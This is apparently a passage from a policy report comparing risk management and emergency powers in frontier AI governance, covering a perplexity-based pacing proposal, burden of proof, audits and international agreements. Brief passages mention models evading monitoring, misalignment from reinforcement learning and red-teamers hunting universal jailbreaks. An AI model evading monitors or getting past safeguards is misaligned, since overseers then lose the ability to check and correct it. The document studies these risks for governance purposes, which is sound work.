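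*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* focuses more on why such gaps exist. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), a group of 29 researchers, review risk management from planning to mitigation and sort the problems by cause. Some problems exist because scientists have not agreed on an answer, some because AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management or may even undermine it, and some because companies have not properly done what everyone agrees they should do. Only the first kind of problem needs more science, and the lack of an internal auditor is not of that kind.

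Several of the problems begin at the planning stage, where standards call for a developer to state a product's intended use and operating conditions. Unlike the maker of an infusion pump, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this. Most AI standards, including ISO 42001, which OpenAI draws on, mainly address systems built for particular tasks. Later stages also have open problems, including how to estimate likelihood and severity, how to decide which risks are acceptable, and when to deploy a model.

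Even the definition of risk is unsettled. ISO 31000, a general standard for organizations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as dangers. By that definition, a late product launch is a risk to a company that wants to grow, so a company could follow the standard conscientiously and still mostly manage risks to itself. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to this safety definition.

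### The dispute over perplexity

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, which raised the question of how to measure their speed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an answer on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which requires no estimate of harm, and use it to help set shared safety standards.

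A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token of a text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts texts that it did not see in training, and a lower score is better. It is *e* raised to the power of an average, which is the mean negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Researchers usually report the average itself, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures this average on its own internal source code, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99.

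Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of OpenAI's proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be, and expects current ways of auditing a model's alignment to become less reliable. He therefore proposes that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

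Perplexity is even further from expected harm than a capability threshold is, because it does not show what a model can do or who might use it. This is also its main attraction, because a limit on perplexity would take effect whether or not anyone had foreseen a particular danger. Companies can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and looking for unknown ones was among the weakest areas in the twelve frameworks.

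Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool. As the basis for a limit, however, he thought it had three drawbacks, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out in detail:

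- It misses improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- It is easy to game. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as capable, at almost no cost.
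- It would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over that period, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from work done after pretraining. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so a limit might constrain companies more today than it would have in 2024.

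*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* also gives a rough estimate of how much a limit would achieve. Ivanov studied models whose files anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would also put more effort into other methods once the cap blocked this one. But even a much smaller slowdown would achieve far more than the two or three days that forecasters expected from Anthropic's six-week delay.

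Companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average surprise per token. If a model's total surprise at a sentence is 12 units, the average is 1.2 over ten tokens and 0.8 over fifteen, although the model has predicted the sentence equally well. A simple limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to dislike such a limit, but Kaplan's three objections would hold for any company. Measuring all companies' models on the same texts, and averaging per character, would remove most of the comparison problem.

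Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game perplexity. In their absurd example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in training. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and that somebody could steal these methods or a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. They still favor the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party decides whether companies comply, though Pachocki did not name one.

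Lawmakers have had similar trouble with proxies. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many governments' rules assumed AI would become more capable through more pretraining, just as companies were turning to models that spend longer reasoning about each answer. Thresholds for computing power, like those in the EU and California, rest on the same assumption. Any single measure works only while companies keep improving their models in the way it tracks.

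Kaplan's remedy is for companies to measure three things in addition to loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants more attention to monitoring and to AI's share of the work on new models. These measures relate more directly to the danger than loss does, but they are harder to define and leave more room for interpretation, so a company that wants to continue can argue that the most worrying of the four measurements is the least reliable.

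### Who has to prove what

Nobody can estimate many of these risks well, so much depends on what the law requires when evidence is missing. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it would oblige states to regulate AI to reduce a possible risk of human extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely extinction is. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content, so their conclusion is more a legal argument than a description of what courts now require.

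This version of precaution only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. A stricter version would forbid an activity until its promoters had shown it was safe. Nuclear regulation is close to the stricter version, because nobody may build or run a reactor without a license. Frontier AI governance mostly follows the weaker version. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards despite its doubts, and OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra.

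The burden of proof depends on how far an investigation has gone. If tests leave a specific and serious doubt, the company takes a precautionary approach and treats the model as dangerous until it can show otherwise. If nobody has thought of a danger or designed a test for it, development continues without anyone having to prove the model is safe. According to Stelling and colleagues, most frameworks use noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing. Several also measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

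Many industries got safety rules only after a disaster. Behrens and Özcan mention that the United States introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976. Learning from accidents is reasonable for dams, because one collapse leaves the others standing and teaches engineers something about them. But the first AI disaster might be irreversible, which is the strongest reason for making developers prove safety before one happens.

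Strict precaution sets a test that no general-purpose model could pass. No developer can show that a model will never help anyone do serious harm, just as no one can show this about a chemistry textbook. Delay also has risks, since a hospital that waits a year for an AI system that finds flaws in its software is exposed to those flaws for that year. The British nuclear standard is a compromise, because it leaves the burden of proof on operators but does not require them to prove that nothing can go wrong.

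OpenAI's leaders have since proposed moving the burden of proof further toward developers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits and to have safeguards ready before each step up in capability. Under that rule, as under Pachocki's, companies would have to stop at a known point even if no test had found anything wrong, which would be considerably more precautionary than present practice. But moving the burden of proof to developers achieves little if they also decide whether their own proof is good enough.

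### Political choices inside technical ones

How many deaths to tolerate in the calculation above is a political choice. A new model mostly benefits the company's owners and customers, while people who have never used it may die in an attack. Voters and legislatures normally argue about how to balance such benefits and risks. Once an official or a company has expressed the answer as a threshold, the argument tends to shift to whether a model has crossed it, and only specialists can take part in that.

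Several researchers whom Lingevičius discusses have made this criticism of European AI policy. Regine Paul, a political scientist, argues that regulators use the idea of risk to decide how to think about AI and to present its future the way they prefer. Others find that officials use risk estimates to justify the measures they have chosen, or that the approach gives no protection against dangers they have not prioritized. Lingevičius concludes more broadly that the language of risk lets the EU set political priorities while describing AI as a neutral technology. The American legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued similarly in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that treating AI's harms as risks is a choice with consequences, because risk regulation suits harms that people can count and tends to lead regulators to repair a technology instead of asking whether anyone should use it.

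Companies choose which dangers their frameworks cover. A framework that covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving AI leaves out mass unemployment, which many citizens might put first. Companies have sensible reasons to keep the list short, since their security staff cannot do much about unemployment. But the list affects what a company spends money on, and people outside the company did not vote on it.

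Depoliticization can also make severe measures easier to accept. Lingevičius cites Andrew Neal's research on Frontex, the EU's border agency. Neal linked the language of risk with avoiding open securitization of the border, and described an "incremental normalization" rather than a dramatic exception. Critics of riskification are right that it can be a quiet form of power, because a controversial measure introduced as part of a risk assessment may never face the debate that an emergency decree would provoke.

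Self-assessment also creates an ordinary conflict of interest. A nuclear operator wants its reactor to be safe but also wants it to open on time, so a regulator checks its calculations. AI companies have the same mixed motives, and they have also chosen the limit they are measured against. Even honest staff will find it hard to hold back a release worth billions of dollars when they are the only check on their employer.

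### What outsiders can check

A defender of risk management can reply that critics have learned a lot from the documents it produces. Stelling and colleagues could score twelve companies on 65 criteria because the companies had published their frameworks. Nobody could have done the same with the confidential letter that removed two of Anthropic's models from the market in June 2026, or with the government's unpublished rules on access to new models. Like risk management, emergency rule takes decisions out of public debate, but it usually keeps the documents from the public too.

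Some outsiders now see more than the published documents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, monitor the measurements and report incidents.

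METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, suggests how useful such access is. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Their agreement let METR disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, so publishing it all would not have settled every argument.

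This is much better than complete secrecy, because readers know that evidence is missing, roughly what it concerned, and that someone outside the company has seen it. But they have to trust METR's judgment, and METR had access because Anthropic allowed it, whereas a nuclear inspector does not need the operator's goodwill. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should reduce this dependence, at least when checking whether a company follows its own framework.

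Auditors can establish whether a company stayed within its limit, but they have no special authority to decide whether 100 expected deaths a year is too many. Nuclear regulators get that authority from legislatures, which can change the law or replace the people who apply it. A legislature could do the same for AI without inventing precise probabilities, for example by adopting the British nuclear standard and giving a public office the power to reject a developer's safety case. Companies would still supply most of the evidence and specialists would review most of it, but voters unhappy with the result would know which politicians were responsible.

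## What each approach allows and what it rules out

Suppose an AI company has given a new model to a few hundred early customers in the United States and plans to offer it to everyone next month. Its testers then find that the model can break into well-defended company networks without human help, taking full control from an ordinary employee's account in three of ten trials. The company and the government could handle this finding as a risk or as an emergency. Their choice would determine who may act, on what evidence, for how long and with what review.

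### The finding as a risk

The company first rates the model. Its safety advisers compare the trial results with the threshold in its safety framework, and its executives accept or reject their advice. Three successes are enough to meet the threshold, because it concerns what the model can do at its best. The executives have a commercial reason to keep the rating low, but others can question the rating. Before selling the model in Europe, the executives must explain their assessment to the EU's AI Office. An employee in California who thinks they have understated the danger can report this to the state's attorney general, and state law forbids the company to retaliate.

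Engineers then add safeguards that have to last as long as the model is in use, such as filters that block requests for help with break-ins. Testers try to get past these safeguards, but the evidence here is weaker because testers have to guess how hard real criminals will try. Before the release of Fable 5, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US and British governments, attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, so it also kept customers' data for 30 days to let its staff study attacks.

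The company next releases the model in stages. Security firms and hospitals get its full hacking abilities first, so that they can repair their systems, and everyone else gets a filtered version later. Early access determines who has time to prepare, but the company alone picks the first group, and a small water utility that it leaves out has nobody to appeal to.

After the general release, the company monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. If criminals use it to shut down a power grid, the first report to the AI Office is due within two days. The EU AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it, and the company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

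### The finding as an emergency

If a summary of the same ten trials reached the US Commerce Secretary, the Secretary could order the company to cut off access that evening. Such an order requires little evidence. According to Anthropic, officials gave only verbal evidence for the directive it received in June 2026. The official also need not name a threshold, so the order could be based on one successful trial as easily as on three.

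The government's side of the June dispute came mostly from anonymous officials. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites one who complained about how Anthropic had responded to problems with Fable 5 and said the experience had damaged trust. The complaint may be fair, but it is hard to rebut because it concerns the company's attitude and no test can settle it.

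A withdrawal affects many people besides the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, warned companies to search their software for connections to the two models, since a sales tool or a coding program might be sending them requests automatically. In the invented case, an early customer using the model to repair its network would lose access to the model before finishing the repairs.

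The official may have good reason to hide the methods of attack, but secrecy also keeps the warning from competitors whose models have the same ability. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the nature of the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and how likely other models are to have similar weaknesses. Commerce could have done most of this without helping a hacker. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

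Challenging an export control decision in court is possible but difficult, because Congress exempted these decisions from the main law under which courts review federal agencies. A challenger has to argue that the official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Another company, Legion Legaltech, filed the June 23 lawsuit that the Harvard Law Review discusses. A developer that will need the same department's goodwill for its next model has a strong reason not to sue.

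The order lasts until the official lifts it. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce ended the June controls after reviewing the security concerns. The department that imposed the controls also decided whether they were still necessary.

| | Handled as a risk | Handled as an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The company, and regulators if it breaks the rules | A minister or senior official |
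| Evidence | Tests against a published threshold | Whatever convinces the official |
| Speed | Overnight if the company is willing, otherwise weeks or months | Hours |
| Duration | As long as the model is in use | Until the official lifts the order |
| Secrecy | Published summaries without sensitive details | Secret unless the official or the company decides otherwise |
| Review | Regulators, auditors and courts, but no appeal for customers whom the company turns away | Few grounds for a lawsuit |
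| Reversibility | The company can tighten or loosen safeguards at each stage | The official can restore access quickly, but customers may have left |

Governments can also combine the two approaches. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, which is an ordinary way to manage risk. But it limited the release at the government's request, which Sam Altman called "bad news", and the wider launch followed only after the administration approved it in July, according to the Center for American Progress. Officials therefore controlled the timing of the company's staged release, using criteria that nobody outside could check.

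### Can risk governance stop a technology?

Risk managers can stop particular products and uses of a technology, despite the common complaint that they only put conditions on it. The EU has banned some uses of AI outright, and sixteen companies promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not bring below their threshold. A company that withdrew the model in the invented case because the model failed a test would still be managing a risk.

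Ordinary law can even close down an industry. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the German government hastily ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut for three months. A court later ruled that the order was unlawful for the Biblis plant, partly because the authorities had not given the operator a proper hearing. Parliament meanwhile passed a law to close all the country's reactors in stages. The Constitutional Court upheld most of that law but required some compensation, and the last three reactors shut in April 2023.

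But legislators made that decision, not safety regulators, and a year earlier they had voted to extend the reactors' lives. Voters had changed their minds about a risk that specialists had managed for decades. This fits Corry's account, in which risk politics produces lasting programs for living with a danger whose source is expected to remain.

Economic interests also favor conditional permission. *From objective to constituted risk* (2016), an article on EU innovation policy, accepts that safety is a legitimate reason to limit a technology. But it argues that because limits are so costly, risk policies tend to admit only safety arguments that fit a supposedly objective scientific picture of risk. Policymakers do not openly consider an innovation's purposes. An objector therefore has to identify a hazard, and once regulators accept that it exists, they usually look for a condition that would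 reduce it.

Aviation shows how strong this pull can be. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed and killed 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a repair the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. Three days later the agency grounded every MAX in the country, which it already had the power to do after the first crash.

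American AI law has followed a similar course. California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which Druzin and colleagues mention, would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban, then gave it up in negotiations with the governor. Lawmakers could include a power to stop a model in ordinary law, but political opposition has so far defeated their attempts.

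A zero-tolerance rule might be impossible to meet. Anthropic suspects that no company can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if a narrow bypass justified a recall. An advocate of strict precaution might answer that nobody should release one. That position is coherent, but it sets the acceptable risk at zero, which leaves no role for risk management.

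Risk governance cannot deliver a general halt to more capable AI that applies whatever the tests show. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from groups with very different fears. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, and wants the world to halt development or strictly control it. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms to marginalized communities, wants people to be able to refuse harmful systems even when engineers know how to build them. Neither demand depends on a model failing an evaluation. Oldenburg and Papyshev think such stories narrow the options that governments consider, though they read only one text for each position and did not trace its influence on policy.

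A general halt may not require securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. That claim seems too strong for registration. The United States began requiring companies to submit new drugs to a regulator in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and nobody had to claim that the nation's survival was at stake. Congress could also pass the superintelligence ban bill by an ordinary vote. The claim is more convincing for a worldwide halt, because no legislature can bind developers in a rival country.

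### What emergency powers gain and cost

Supporters of emergency action value its speed and authority, but other approaches can also act quickly. The June directive took effect within hours. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra within a day of concluding that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and the aviation agency grounded the MAX in an afternoon.

Declaring an emergency gives an official authority over a company that won't cooperate, without waiting for a new law. Suppose the company in the invented case had no safety framework and was about to publish the model's files for anyone to download. If the official stopped it by mistake, the company would lose some weeks of business, but if the danger was real and the official did nothing, nobody could recall the files once thousands of people had copied them. This is the strongest case for an emergency order, and even the Center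 for American Progress, a liberal think tank that strongly criticizes the present system, accepts that the executive may sometimes need to act against a model.

Even then, some measures remain unavailable. The United States has classified nuclear weapons research under laws that date from 1946, but a similar attempt to suppress AI papers would run into the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the government to forbid a publication in advance.

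Secrecy makes mistakes more likely, because the official issuing an order does not hear from people who know what it will disrupt. If Anthropic was right that other public models had the ability that prompted the June directive, the order took a tool from defenders while attackers could still use those other models. An open process would have let security experts raise this beforehand, but in June they had to raise it in a letter after the models were no longer available.

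Discretion also invites abuse. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which an administration secretly gives one political party early access to the best model before an election, or holds back a company's product while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) presents the June executive order as part of a wider pattern of governing by executive discretion, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes interventions in one company after another without clear rules. Without such rules, companies have to guess what officials want, and an official can punish a company without giving the real reason.

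The directive's critics and Anthropic, its target, want roughly the same remedy. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An official could still act within a day under such a law and justify the decision afterwards, so the government would lose little except the freedom to keep its reasons secret. The power would be a standing part of risk governance, much like the power to ground an aircraft.

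Rivalry is a harder problem to solve through legislation, because people who fear a rival can use that fear to argue against restraint as well as for it. According to Just Security, Trump pulled a draft of the June order in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in the race with China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned of the same danger after the government restricted the Anthropic and OpenAI models. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. A government that accepted such advice would be using emergency authority to speed up AI development.

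*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments seeking AI for national security have already weakened safety standards. According to the paper, they have neglected safety thresholds that engineers established during the nuclear arms race, and have let people with an interest in selling and deploying AI choose how much risk to tolerate. The mechanism is plausible, but companies also set their own risk tolerances in civilian risk management, so the conflict of interest does not come from the language of security alone.

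A drawback particular to risk management is that demand for it may never end. In *Beck and beyond*, Krahmann argued that the private security industry's move from security to risk let companies identify ever more dangers that nobody can eliminate, so that customers need permanent protection and the companies earn permanent profits. AI developers could be in a similar position if they sell both models that find software flaws and services that repair them. They would have a commercial reason to keep customers worried, even though the flaws would be real.

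### Agreements between states

For the most capable models, domestic rules of either kind may achieve little if developers elsewhere ignore them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think risk management is the better basis for lasting agreements because states can acknowledge a serious danger without keeping everyone in permanent urgency or calling another party an enemy. They can also fit risk management into the agencies and procedures they already have. The two authors add demanding conditions: states have to build trust, manage risks openly and by common standards, and update their rules as fast as the technology changes.

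National security measures can sometimes also support global security, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call a positive linkage. For example, a government that fears AI-assisted biological weapons might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology and DNA suppliers to screen orders more strictly. It would act to protect its own citizens, but the rules would also hinder attackers in other countries who relied on those models or suppliers. States may also share a motive, since none wants private groups to acquire the means of mass violence. Each could start with domestic measures and negotiate later about whatever it cannot handle alone.

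Whether a measure protects everyone depends on how officials design it. Better defenses for hospitals and open-source software would be a good example of a measure that does, because other countries could copy them and everyone who uses the repaired software would benefit. The June directive would not be, because it targeted only foreigners.

The opposing argument is that risk management will never persuade great powers to accept binding limits, because each would have to give up a possible military and economic advantage and let others check that it had done so. As long as a government may weigh the risks of AI against its benefits, it can decide that being ahead is worth the risks. Proponents of this argument think only a danger to every government's own survival would change that calculation, so they want a successful macrosecuritization, which Sears found to be rare.

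There is some historical evidence for each side. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. But shared fear of atomic weapons had not been enough to produce an agreement in 1946. States also sometimes break binding promises, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

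The best precedent for risk management is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. It began with partial cuts in the production of harmful chemicals and gave poorer countries more time. Governments then tightened the limits in response to findings from expert panels, until they had phased out most of the chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty. But manufacturers were already developing substitutes, and military strength did not depend on having better refrigerants, so states had much less to lose than they would by stopping frontier AI development.

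Agreeing that AI is dangerous may not be enough either. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that the United States, the EU and China have come to describe AI as a security problem in similar terms, while their ways of governing it have diverged. It attributes this to the institutions that turn a perceived threat into policy. In China, for instance, officials treat threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and respond with comprehensive, state-centered regulation. The study compares language and institutions, so it cannot show how the three would behave in a negotiation over common limits.

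There is very little direct evidence about such negotiations. The 25 texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed are mostly American, and none is an agreement between states. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, uses the language of risk, but Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address existential danger. It also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and China took no part in drafting it.

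No pair of rival great powers has yet accepted a binding limit on frontier AI, whether framed as a common risk or a common threat. In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers. Neither understanding limits what a company may build.
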